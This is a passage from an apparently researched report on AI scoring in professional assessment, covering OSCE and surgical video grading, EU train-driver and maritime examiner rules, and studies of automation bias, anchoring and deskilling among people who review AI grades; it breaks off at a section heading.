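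In the study by Gao and colleagues, the AI was probably harsher on the weakest students, although the paper concludes that it was relatively generous to them, which would be a serious fault in an examination. The teacher's mark minus the AI's shrank as marks rose, and the AI's lowest mark was 77 while the teachers' lowest was 84. The AI could still pass students who should fail, because its ranking matched the teachers' only loosely (a correlation of 0.50), and a student near the bottom of the teachers' list could easily land in the middle of the AI's. Gao and colleagues recommend using such scores for practice and as extra evidence, but not to decide alone who passes, and this holds up whichever reading is right.

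### Scoring surgeons on video

Surgeons often record robotic operations, and software can grade the recordings. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* introduced SAIS, a system that recognises the steps of an operation, the surgeon's gestures and the surgeon's skill. *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of SAIS on prostate operations at hospitals in California, Texas and Germany. SAIS rated two skills, handling the needle and driving it through tissue, as high or low. For needle driving at the Californian hospital, where the team had trained it, SAIS had an area under the curve of 0.82. This means that, given one clip that human raters had judged high-skill and one they had judged low-skill, it ranked the two correctly 82% of the time.

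Kiyasseh and colleagues call a wrongly low rating underskilling and a wrongly high one overskilling. The rates differed between groups of surgeons, and the disadvantaged group varied by location. In Houston, 43% of the low ratings that SAIS gave less experienced surgeons for needle driving were wrong, compared with 20% for surgeons who had done more than 100 robotic operations. In California, the experienced surgeons had the higher rate, 25% compared with 15%. A hospital that checked for bias only among its own surgeons could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about surgeons elsewhere.

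The error rate even varied with the patient's anatomy. In Germany, about 20% of low ratings for needle handling were wrong when the patient had a smaller prostate, compared with 7% when it was larger. Surgeons have little control over prostate size, just as the first officer had no control over the gust.

The team reduced the bias by also training SAIS to predict which video frames human experts considered important. For the worst-affected groups in California, this improved the reliability of low ratings for needle driving by 19% to 32%, but one of those gains shrank to 1% in Germany. Two other remedies reduced underskilling but made overskilling about 7% worse. A certifying board would have good reason to reject those two remedies, because overskilling can let an unready surgeon pass.

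More recent studies also show that a score may not cover the whole job. *Multimodal deep learning for objective skill assessment in robot-assisted vesico-urethral anastomosis* (2026) covers the stitching that joins the bladder to the urethra after prostate surgery. Three raters scored needle work, stitch placement and knot tying, but there were too few recordings of knots to train a model, so the software doesn't grade them and a surgeon who ties bad knots could still get an excellent score. *Decoding surgical competence* (2026) analyses hand movements in a simulated lung operation. Its novices were medical students who had never operated, so almost any measure would separate them from specialists. It also found differences between specialists and surgeons partway through learning the operation, which is closer to what a board needs to know.

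No American board appears to certify surgeons on an AI score. *An American Board of Surgery Pilot of Video Assessment* (Pryor, Lendvay and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of video assessment with 274 surgeons as a possible addition to certification. To be certified by the board, surgeons must complete residency and pass two examinations, which test knowledge and reasoning. The board relies mostly on the residency programme to vouch for how well they operate. AI video scoring would therefore add a test that the board doesn't have, whereas in aviation it would assess a skill that an examiner already judges by watching the pilot fly.

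At the ABMS conference, the surgeon Ozanan Meireles said AI's effect on board certification was still to come. A surgical society he works with has collected 1,000 gallbladder surgery videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries for testing AI models. Because SAIS's results varied between three hospitals, that breadth is probably more useful than another improvement at one of them.

### Boards, accreditors and the GMC

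The American Board of Radiology has one of the clearest policies on AI. *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards*, by board leaders Kaufman, Canon and Wagner (2026), describes an "inviolable requirement" to keep score determinations and certification decisions within the sphere of human responsibility. Responsibility alone would be a weak safeguard, but the board's *A Few FAQs About the ABR and AI* also gives a plain "no" to AI making scoring or certification decisions. The board bans generative AI from producing examination content, including images. It would consider AI pilots in low-risk areas, with human oversight and notice to candidates.

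The radiology board's ban on AI in certification is its own policy, which it can change, and it doesn't bind other specialties. The American Board of Family Medicine is building language models into the platform that doctors use to test their own knowledge, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Advance Certification, Physician Learning, and Diagnostic Excellence* (2025). The two boards may not disagree much, since self-assessment is meant to help doctors learn and radiology's ban covers certification. Runyon (2025), a scientist at NBME, which helps run the American licensing examinations, has presented work on using GPT models to grade OSCE notes.

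The binding rules for medical schools and training programmes mostly concern who does the assessing. The ACGME, which accredits American residency programmes, requires each programme to have a committee of teaching staff that reviews trainees' progress and advises the programme director, who makes the final evaluation. The LCME, which accredits American medical schools, requires them to assess students in several ways, including direct observation. In Britain, the GMC's 2016 education standards require assessors to have expertise in what they assess and to be able to justify their decisions. British medical schools run the clinical part of the national licensing assessment under the GMC's requirements.

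None of these provisions stops software from preparing a score that a person then adopts, but they make it awkward to use a score that no one takes responsibility for. A British examiner who had never looked at a student's performance could hardly justify the result. It is less clear whether a teacher who watches three minutes of video selected by software has directly observed the student.

In the EU, software that grades medical students would be high-risk under the education heading of the AI Act, which will legally require human oversight from December 2027. The Act does not apply to a Texas school grading its own students, so the school can largely choose its own review rules.

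### When people see only the exceptions

Suppose 200 students take an OSCE, and a panel of experienced examiners who watched everything would fail 20 of them. The school uses software instead. It fails 17 of those 20 and passes the other three. It also fails three students whom the panel would have passed. Software and panel agree on 194 results, or 97%, and since chance alone would give 82%:

κ = (0.97 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.83

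This matches the kappa that Jamieson Lab reports for MAPLES, although that figure measures agreement with expert raters, not necessarily on pass/fail decisions.

Teachers now review all 20 fails. If they judge every one correctly, they confirm 17 and reverse three. The school has saved 90% of its grading work, and no student has failed unfairly. But nobody reviews the three wrong passes, so the only mistakes left in the results are unready students who passed.

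| What people review | Results reviewed | Wrong fails left | Wrong passes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All fails | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| All fails and a random tenth of passes | 38 | 0 | 2.7 on average |
| All fails and the fifth of passes with the lowest AI confidence | 56 | 0 | 0 to 3, depending on whether the AI is unsure when it is wrong |
| Everything | 200 | 0 | 0 |

A small random sample will probably miss any individual error. If teachers check 18 of the 180 students whom the software passed, there is a 73% chance that they find none of the three who were wrongly passed. They would have to check 114 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. The sample is more useful as a test of the software. Over six similar examinations, checking a tenth of the passes each time would give about an 85% chance of finding at least one wrong pass, and the school could then regrade the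 whole class or stop using the software. That gives teachers some authority over the software, though probably too late for the students it has already passed.

Checking the passes with the lowest AI confidence could catch more mistakes than checking passes at random, but a school has to measure whether it does. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, the least confident fifth of passes would contain, on average, 0.6 of the three wrong ones. The AI may well be confident when it gives full marks to a vague treatment plan. Checking some high-confidence passes as well would show whether this method works.

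Jamieson Lab describes the faculty as keeping final authority over grades. This is accurate where teachers accept or change every score, as in the walkthrough, and the software would probably be at level 1B on EASA's scale. If a school let unflagged passes stand, the software would be closer to 3A, where a person has limited authority that begins with an alert. Teachers could still change any of the three wrong passes, but nothing would prompt them to open the files.

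Medical schools can tolerate this more easily than airlines because new graduates work under supervision and face further assessments. If each of three later assessments independently missed 15% of unready students, as the software does here, about one in 300 of those students would pass all three. But if the same software marks each time, it may miss the same students each time, and the share who pass all three could stay near 15%. Some of the later assessments therefore need human examiners who form their own view.

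If the OSCE has ten stations, a teacher could instead mark one station for each student without seeing the AI's score. That takes about 10% of the old grading work, the same as reviewing all 20 fails, and a person marks at least part of the exam for every student who passes. One station is weak evidence, but a clear failure there would be a reason for a person to review the other nine.

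## Assessing train drivers and ships' officers

Railways and shipping companies have less freedom than the medical schools in the last section, which could largely decide for themselves when a teacher reviews a mark given by AI. EU law and a worldwide maritime convention set out in some detail who may assess a train driver or a ship's officer, although their drafters did not have AI in mind.

### Two documents for one driver

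A train driver in the EU needs a licence and a certificate. Under *Directive 2007/59/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), the national safety authority issues the licence to applicants who are normally at least 20 and have passed medical and psychological examinations and a test of general railway knowledge. The licence belongs to the driver, lasts ten years and is valid throughout the EU. The railway that employs the driver issues and owns the certificate, which lists the lines and types of train the driver may drive and lapses when the driver leaves. According to *Train Drivers*, a page from the EU's rail agency, ERA, every driver should have held the European licence since October 2018.

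Employers have a larger role in assessing train drivers than in assessing pilots. The employer sets the examination for the certificate and chooses the examiners, who may be its own staff as long as it avoids conflicts of interest. Once certified, drivers must pass checks of their knowledge of the trains and lines at least every three years, and of the language if they aren't native speakers. Airline pilots have a proficiency check every year, so a driver who was wrongly passed can go three times as long before the next check. A driver who loses a certificate can ask the railway to review the decision, and then appeal to the safety authority or an independent body.

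Between checks, the railway must monitor its drivers and act immediately if the results cast doubt on a driver's competence. The Directive leaves the method of monitoring to the railway.

### Who may examine

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 22 November 2011* (2011) defines an examiner as a person with the right skills whom the authorities have recognised "to conduct and score examinations". To run a practical examination on a train, the examiner must have driven professionally for at least four of the previous five years and hold a licence and a certificate for that line and train or similar ones. If the examiner's certificate doesn't cover the line or train, a driver whose certificate does must be present.

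Examiners must also speak and understand the examination language at an upper-intermediate level, have some aptitude for teaching, and show how they will keep their knowledge up to date. They sign a statement that they will examine impartially, free of any pressure or incentive that could affect the result. If the examiner taught the candidate the subject, a second examiner who had no part in the training must conduct the exam. This is stricter than the European rule for pilots, which lets examiners test candidates if they provided no more than a quarter of the required flight instruction.

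Railways may use simulators to examine how a driver applies the operating rules and copes with particularly difficult situations, such as a signal failure in fog. But driving ability has to be tested on the real network, so a simulator can provide only part of the evidence for a new driver's certificate, however good its scoring software becomes.

None of these rules addresses AI in driver assessment. The Decision on examiners doesn't mention AI, and the Directive's article on examinations mentions no machine other than the simulator.

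### The British guidance

Britain kept the system after leaving the EU, and its rail regulator, ORR, now recognises examiners. ORR's *Developing and maintaining staff competence* (2016) covers everyone whose work affects safety on the railway and gives more detail on the quality of assessors. They should themselves be assessed about as rigorously as the staff they assess, both on the job they are judging and on how they judge it. ORR tells companies not to substitute external or one-off qualifications for this assessment. The equivalent for AI would be to treat a vendor's test report as a starting point and test the software again on the company's own drivers, particularly after a change in the operating rules.

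The guidance already covers monitoring from a distance, such as listening to recordings of a signaller's calls or checking a train's speed with a radar gun. If the person monitoring is competent both in the job and in assessment, the company can use the results directly as evidence. Otherwise, the results go to someone who is. Software that analyses a train's data recorder fits the second case fairly well because it has no experience of driving trains, so a competent manager would decide what its findings mean.

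ORR also advises against using non-technical skills, such as attention or communication, as a pass/fail test. The reason for failing a driver should be that they can't do the required tasks safely and reliably. A company that followed this advice couldn't fail a driver for a low machine score on "situation awareness" without evidence of what went wrong with the driving. The record of each assessment should also name the assessor, which would be difficult for a railway that had let software decide the result.

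All of this is guidance, though ORR's inspectors may refer to it when they judge how a company manages its staff.

### Cameras, recorders and continuous assessment

AI is used in the driver's cab mainly as a warning system. In November 2016, a tram took a sharp bend too fast at Croydon, in south London, and overturned, killing seven people. Investigators thought the driver might have fallen asleep for a moment. The operator later fitted a camera system that monitors drivers' eyes, and sounds an alarm and shakes the seat if a driver seems to be nodding off. These alarms are only warnings, but they become part of a critical assessment if the operator counts them and takes drivers with too many off duty.

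Data recorders raise the same issue on a larger scale. They log a train's speed and braking. A manager can check only a sample of journeys by hand, whereas software can check all of them. Railway companies want the law to allow this kind of assessment. CER's *Train Drivers’ Directive* (2026), a position paper from the companies' European lobby, proposes letting railways carry out their periodic checks through "continuous assessment and/or other means", without involving the safety authorities. CER argues that for some companies this is the best way to notice promptly that a driver's knowledge needs updating. The paper also proposes dropping the three-yearly check on a type of train for anyone who has driven that type in the meantime.

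CER has a point, because one check in three years is a small sample of anyone's driving. But the proposal doesn't specify who or what would do the assessing. Continuous assessment by people would be very expensive, so software is the obvious candidate, and it would make far more judgements than any examiner does.

Suppose a suburban driver makes 5,000 station stops a year, and the software wrongly records a serious braking error at one stop in a thousand. A careful driver would then have about five errors wrongly recorded each year. If three recorded errors took a driver off duty, and the software's mistakes fell at random, about seven in eight careful drivers would be taken off duty within a year. Real mistakes would probably cluster, for instance on lines where fallen leaves make the rails slippery, so some drivers would fare much worse than others. A railway could avoid this by comparing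 each driver's error rate with those of others on the same line in the same weather, but it can't simply apply a tolerance that works well in a single test to continuous use.

Automation also makes the recorder weaker evidence of a driver's skill, because when a train starts and stops itself, its braking record shows how well the automatic system drives. CER warns that drivers of such trains may lose their skills for lack of daily practice, and suggests more simulator training. Simulators may therefore become the main way to test whether these drivers can still drive, so it becomes more important to score simulator sessions correctly. On trains with no driver, control centre staff would take over in an emergency, and CER wants studies before anyone writes rules on their qualifications.

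### A revision under way

The Commission is revising the Directive. Trackopedia's *EC plans regulation on Train Drivers Directive from 2026* reported that the Commission planned to propose a regulation in the second quarter of 2026. It would apply directly in every member state. EIM's *Revision of Directive 2007/59/EC on the Certification of Train Drivers* (2026), a position paper from the companies that manage the tracks, still called the proposal "forthcoming" in June. The European Parliament and Council's 2007 Directive, last amended in 2019, remains in force.

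Most of the debate concerns language and staff shortages. When the driver of a maintenance train doesn't know the line, EIM wants to allow someone who does to sit beside them, even if that person isn't a train driver. Both lobbies support automatic translation between drivers and signallers, which some of their members are already testing. Neither paper proposes using AI to assess drivers.

The 2019 amendment, which allows pilot projects with alternatives to the usual language requirements, could still serve as a model for AI assessment. A railway that wants to try a translation tool must show that using it will be at least as safe as following the normal rules, consult staff representatives, and first test the tool in operation with drivers who speak the language. The safety authorities give an opinion and the Commission decides. Permission lasts at most three years, and the railway must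 report the results.

A trial of software that scores drivers could follow the same steps, with a recognised examiner also scoring each examination. The requirement to test the tool on people who don't depend on it is the best part of the procedure, because it would show how often the software was wrong before any driver's certificate was at stake.

### What the maritime rules ask of an assessor

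Ships' officers come under the International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW), a treaty that IMO adopted in 1978. National authorities issue the certificates, and officers must show at least every five years that they are still competent.

Section A-I/6 of the treaty's mandatory code requires assessors to understand the competence they are assessing, be qualified in the task itself, and have both guidance and practical experience in assessment. To assess on a simulator, they must have practised assessing on that type of simulator under an experienced assessor, and to that assessor's satisfaction. Section A-I/12 requires the simulator to be realistic enough for the purpose and to let the assessor control, monitor and record the exercise.

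Section A-I/12 also comes close to a rule on machine scoring, though it dates from long before today's AI. Assessors must use explicit criteria that minimise subjective judgement, and must treat unvalidated scoring methods with caution. The prime criterion is whether the candidate can do the task safely and effectively, to the assessor's satisfaction.

In one simulator exercise, an officer is on the bridge at night with another ship crossing from the right. Software can easily measure how far apart the ships pass, and scoring against a minimum distance would be consistent. But the international collision rules also call for a change of course large enough for the other ship to notice, and warn against a series of small ones. An officer who made five small turns might pass at a safe distance and get full marks, even though the other crew was unsure throughout what the officer intended. A better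 program could also count the turns, but an assessor would still need to judge whether the officer understood what the other ship was doing or was just lucky.

The code allows for a validated score but doesn't specify how closely the score must match assessors' judgements or which mistakes matter most.

### Do these rules already exclude a machine?

The wording of the rail rules supports the view that a machine may not decide. The examiner must do the scoring, and must be a person with a driving licence, years of experience in the cab and a signed promise of impartiality. Software cannot qualify, because a licence requires nine years of schooling and a hearing test. If a program scores the examination and nobody reconsiders the result, no examiner has scored it, and the railway has arguably issued the certificate without the examination that the law requires. The maritime code supports the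 same view, because the assessor must be satisfied with the exercise and can hardly be so without looking at it.

The opposing view is that these qualifications determine who must be in charge, not what instruments that person may use. The Directive requires examiners only to oversee the examinations, not to conduct and score them. For medical and psychological fitness, it explicitly lets someone else do the examining under a professional's supervision. When several people conduct an examination, the Decision requires recognition only for the one who leads it. An examiner who doesn't know the line may rely on a driver who does. Few people would object if a computer marked a multiple-choice paper on signals.

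The weakest part of the case for this view is that a testing company might argue that its software's score is the company's own. The Decision's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, mention a "person or entity" applying to become an examiner, and the Directive lets recognised "bodies" test knowledge of a line. But a recital can't override the definition in the Decision's main text, which refers to a person. Even a recognised body would need staff with the required competence, or the requirement would mean nothing.

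The argument about supervision is stronger, but it applies better to some examinations than others. It works well for a written paper, where people have settled the answers beforehand, but badly for the driving test, where the examiner must be an experienced driver because the answers aren't settled. Simulator exercises fall in between. On balance, the rules prevent software from being the examiner and probably rule out a practical result that no examiner has considered, but they don't prevent an examiner from agreeing with every score the software proposes.

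The requirement of independence is harder to apply. Software can't be bribed or influenced by friendship with a candidate, but somebody chooses the pass mark. Railways are short of drivers, and a railway could make the test easier for every candidate by relaxing the tolerance in its software, without putting pressure on any examiner. The examiner's signed statement doesn't cover a manager who changes the setting. The safety authority could deal with this by approving the tolerances and any changes to them.

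The rule about second examiners may also be useful for software. If a simulator's program coaches drivers through signal failures for weeks and then scores their examination on signal failures, a driver who has learned what the program rewards will do well, whether or not the program is right. A human trainer who had coached the driver would have to let someone else conduct the examination, and there is no good reason to be more lenient with a program.

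These protections apply to examinations. When monitoring casts doubt on a driver's competence, the railway must act at once, and the Directive doesn't require an examiner to look at the evidence first. Software could therefore play a much larger part in taking a driver off duty than in granting a certificate. In Britain, ORR's guidance would involve a competent person. In the EU, the AI Act's duty of human oversight should cover such software from December 2027, because the software evaluates workers.

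A driver who may be dangerous should be taken off duty before the case is reviewed, since the next train leaves in a few minutes. The review can follow within days. If the Commission accepts continuous assessment, it could require a recognised examiner who had no part in the monitoring to review the recordings, hear the driver's account and decide whether the driver returns to work.

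## Whether people who can overrule an AI do so

Every arrangement described so far, from EASA's lower AI levels to the faculty reviews in Dallas, assumes that a person who has the authority to overrule an AI will do so when it is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that they be able to overrule it. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist who helped run one of the larger experiments on the subject, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

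Suppose the software in the simulator check proposes a pass for a first officer who should fail. The instructor will correct it only if they notice that the grade is wrong, have grounds for that view that don't come from the software, and have both the time to look into it and enough standing to disagree without suffering for it. Their responsibility must also match their control, or they may grade to avoid blame, as the pilots' unions fear.

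### Noticing a wrong grade

The closest evidence on grading comes from Greek schoolteachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 of them to review a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. In one version, four of the five answers were right, so the exercise deserved an 8. In the other, only one was right, so it deserved a 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so teachers didn't have to find the mistakes themselves. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

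When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this distance by 22%, though the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

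More worryingly, under both labels, teachers who saw the harsh mark removed only about half of its three-point error, even though the answers were on the screen. The pupil was imaginary and the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity, so teachers might take more care over a real certificate. But an instructor in a simulator has a harder job, because nobody provides a list of what the pilot did right.

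Megalokonomou thinks people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. If so, instructors are likely to leave errors like the proposed fail for the heading deviation uncorrected. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to correct the harsh AI mark, so an airline shouldn't assume that the instructors who are most enthusiastic about using the AI will be the best at checking it.

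Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious clinical errors in one group's ChatGPT advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted it, and that the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower.

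Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, covers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside a suggested rating that was sometimes wrong. When the suggestion was correct, both beginners and veterans rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%, still far below 80%. A senior instructor would probably resist a wrong suggested grade more often than a new instructor would.

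Airline pilots have also followed conventional automation when it was wrong. In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), a computer message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, and most later remembered another sign of fire that had never appeared. If instructors' memories work the same way, an AI's proposed fail could change what they recall of the manoeuvre as well as how they grade it.

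Warning people that an AI can make mistakes helps a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned about possible errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. But both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24% and 21%). A warning seems to make people more suspicious, but not much better at judging how suspicious to be.

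### Grounds that don't come from the software

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to the first figure one sees. The figure can come from anyone, so the Greek teachers also stayed too close to a mark they believed a colleague had given.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label the themes in quotations from community discussions. The task is rather like matching an instructor's notes to competencies, and several answers can be reasonable. Workers who saw a language model's suggested labels accepted them so readily that the overall mix of labels changed. They were no faster than workers without suggestions, but they felt more confident. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the standard for judging the language models, the models' scores went up.

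An airline could mislead itself in the same way. Showing graders the software's proposed grade while they work would push them to agree with it, which Ramsdale and colleagues call forcing concordance. It would also raise the vendor's accuracy figures without making the software any better.

The usual remedy is to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's. In the semester-long experiment described in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), university teaching assistants received an AI draft of their feedback only after they had finished grading. The assistants in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) said that they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's suggestions, and that it caught mistakes they had overlooked. They preferred a tool that was too critical to one that was too generous, because they could easily check a false complaint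 but might skip over work that the tool had praised. That preference suits licensing well, because nobody reports the error when a candidate is wrongly passed.

People who answer a question before seeing an AI's answer may still abandon a correct answer afterwards. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. By the paper's counts, the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

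The sources made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right. When a doctor had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, but other work suggests something similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't reverse the loss of accuracy.

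This complicates EASA's emphasis on operational explainability. A plot of the heading with the tolerance marked helps an instructor who missed a real lapse, but it also looks like proof of a lapse when the software has ignored the wind. The plot should therefore show evidence that could count against the verdict, such as the gust, as prominently as the evidence for it.

The benefit also depends on how good the AI is. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate. Over 560 assessments they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. The paper's 7% rate of automation bias is a share of all assessments, including the many where the AI was right, so the share of wrong suggestions that misled someone must have been higher. By contrast, medical teachers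 classified exam questions more accurately with help from a model that was right 95% of the time, according to *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*.

### A thousand checks

The figures in this example are invented. An airline runs 1,000 proficiency checks, and 40 of the pilots should fail. The software correctly proposes a fail for 30 of them and wrongly proposes a pass for the other 10. Without software, instructors would wrongly pass one in five unready pilots, at the same rate among those the software gets right and those it gets wrong. They would therefore wrongly pass eight pilots, six of the 30 the software gets right and two of the 10 it gets wrong.

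Now suppose the instructor sees the software's proposal before grading. They overrule only three of the 10 wrong passes, and they also overrule one of the 30 correct fails, so eight unready pilots pass, as many as without the software.

If the instructor grades first and then sees the software's proposal, they initially fail eight of the 10 unready pilots the software proposes to pass. They change three of those fails to passes after seeing the proposed pass, which is close to the rate at which the dermatologists gave up right answers. Of the 30 unready pilots the software proposes to fail, the instructor initially passes six, then changes four of those to fails after seeing the proposed fail and the replay. In total, seven unready pilots pass.

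| Arrangement (invented figures) | Wrong passes among the 10 the software passed | Wrong passes among the 30 the software failed | Total | Total with no disagreement on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor without software | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Instructor sees the proposal, then grades | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Instructor grades, then sees the proposal and may revise | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| As above, but a second examiner must agree before a fail becomes a pass | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

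Having the instructor grade before seeing the AI's proposal prevents only one wrong pass here, but it makes more of the remaining errors visible in the record. When the instructor sees the proposal first, seven of the eight wrong passes look like ordinary agreement, so a reviewer would have no reason to open them. When the instructor grades first, five of the seven wrong passes leave a disagreement that a training manager can find.

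The last row shows the result if the second examiner sees the three withdrawn fails and restores two. The instructor would lose some authority, because they could no longer withdraw a fail alone. That seems acceptable, since the instructor has already judged the pilot unsafe and changed their mind after seeing the software's assessment. The instructor could still pass a pilot whom the software recommended failing, as with the first officer and the gust.

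The example depends heavily on the assumption that instructors and software miss different pilots. This is plausible if the software reads flight data while the instructor listens to the crew, but less so if the vendor trained the software on instructors' grades. If the eight pilots whom instructors miss were all among the 10 the software misses, at least eight wrong passes would remain in every row, with nothing on file for those pilots.

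Clinical evidence on whether the person or the AI should judge first is mixed too. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. For a grading tool, the record this leaves is the stronger reason for the assessor to grade first.

### Time and standing

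People are most likely to skip an independent check of automation when their mental load is high, according to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The review explained over-reliance on automation as a problem of limited attention. An instructor who plays the air traffic controller, runs the simulator and takes notes has a high mental load.

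When the pathologists worked under time pressure, they accepted wrong advice about as often as before, roughly 7% of the time, but their estimates ended up further from the truth. The length of the working day may matter too. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* covers 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, in which doctors inspected the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors using software that marks suspicious spots on the screen found at least one adenoma in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but in only 39.9% of later ones. Doctors without the software found one in about 40% all day. The early and later patients were different people, so fatigue isn't the only possible explanation, but the software seems to have stopped helping after a few hours.

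The effect of professional standing is much harder to study, because a volunteer in an experiment has no manager who will ask why they disagreed and no career that could suffer. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about an instructor whose airline treats frequent overrides as poor concordance, and real behaviour could easily be more deferential than in the experiments.

Small details of the software can also discourage instructors from disagreeing with it. If instructors must write a sentence only when they overrule it, agreeing is always quicker. An airline could ask for the sentence when instructors enter their first grade, before they see the software's proposal, at least for grades near the pass mark. Agreeing and disagreeing would then take the same effort.

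Some evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate how readily people defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinical trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. When the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which consultations had used the chatbot, they did little better than chance. The doctors evidently weren't copying its conclusions. They may also have paid it little attention, in which case they would have avoided its mistakes but missed out on its help.

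### Whether the skill lasts

The "cognitive erosion" that the heads of training fear is a form of deskilling, in which people lose a skill because a machine has taken over the task. The evidence that AI causes deskilling comes mainly from colonoscopy.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards.

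The six-point fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study can't show that lost skill caused it. The two groups of patients differed in age and sex. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for American gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) adds that it isn't clear whether the centres randomly assigned all the later patients to days without AI.

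One of the paper's own figures also gives reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall in detection. On days with the software, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% before it was introduced. Since AI usually raises detection or leaves it unchanged, busier doctors or different patients probably explain part of the fall. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, so this evidence is not conclusive.

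The study closest to a replication found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
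|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for the mix of patients, neither group had changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The result for the experienced doctors doesn't rule out a fall of about five points, which would be nearly as large as the Polish effect. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, which is too few to show much.

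Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies examined different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. People may look less carefully while they are used to having AI help, and recover after they stop using it. If so, the risk for an airline arises when the software is down and an instructor who is used to it has to grade alone.

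Other studies are mostly reassuring, though none is strong. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal", but doctors can improve over three years for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six people. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five trials, says the priority for research is still whether trainees who learn with AI can later work without it.

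Research on pilots suggests which skills instructors should worry about losing. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Grading consists almost entirely of that kind of thinking. The heads of training therefore have reason to fear that instructors grade worse after working with AI, but no study here measured whether they do.

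### Responsibility without control

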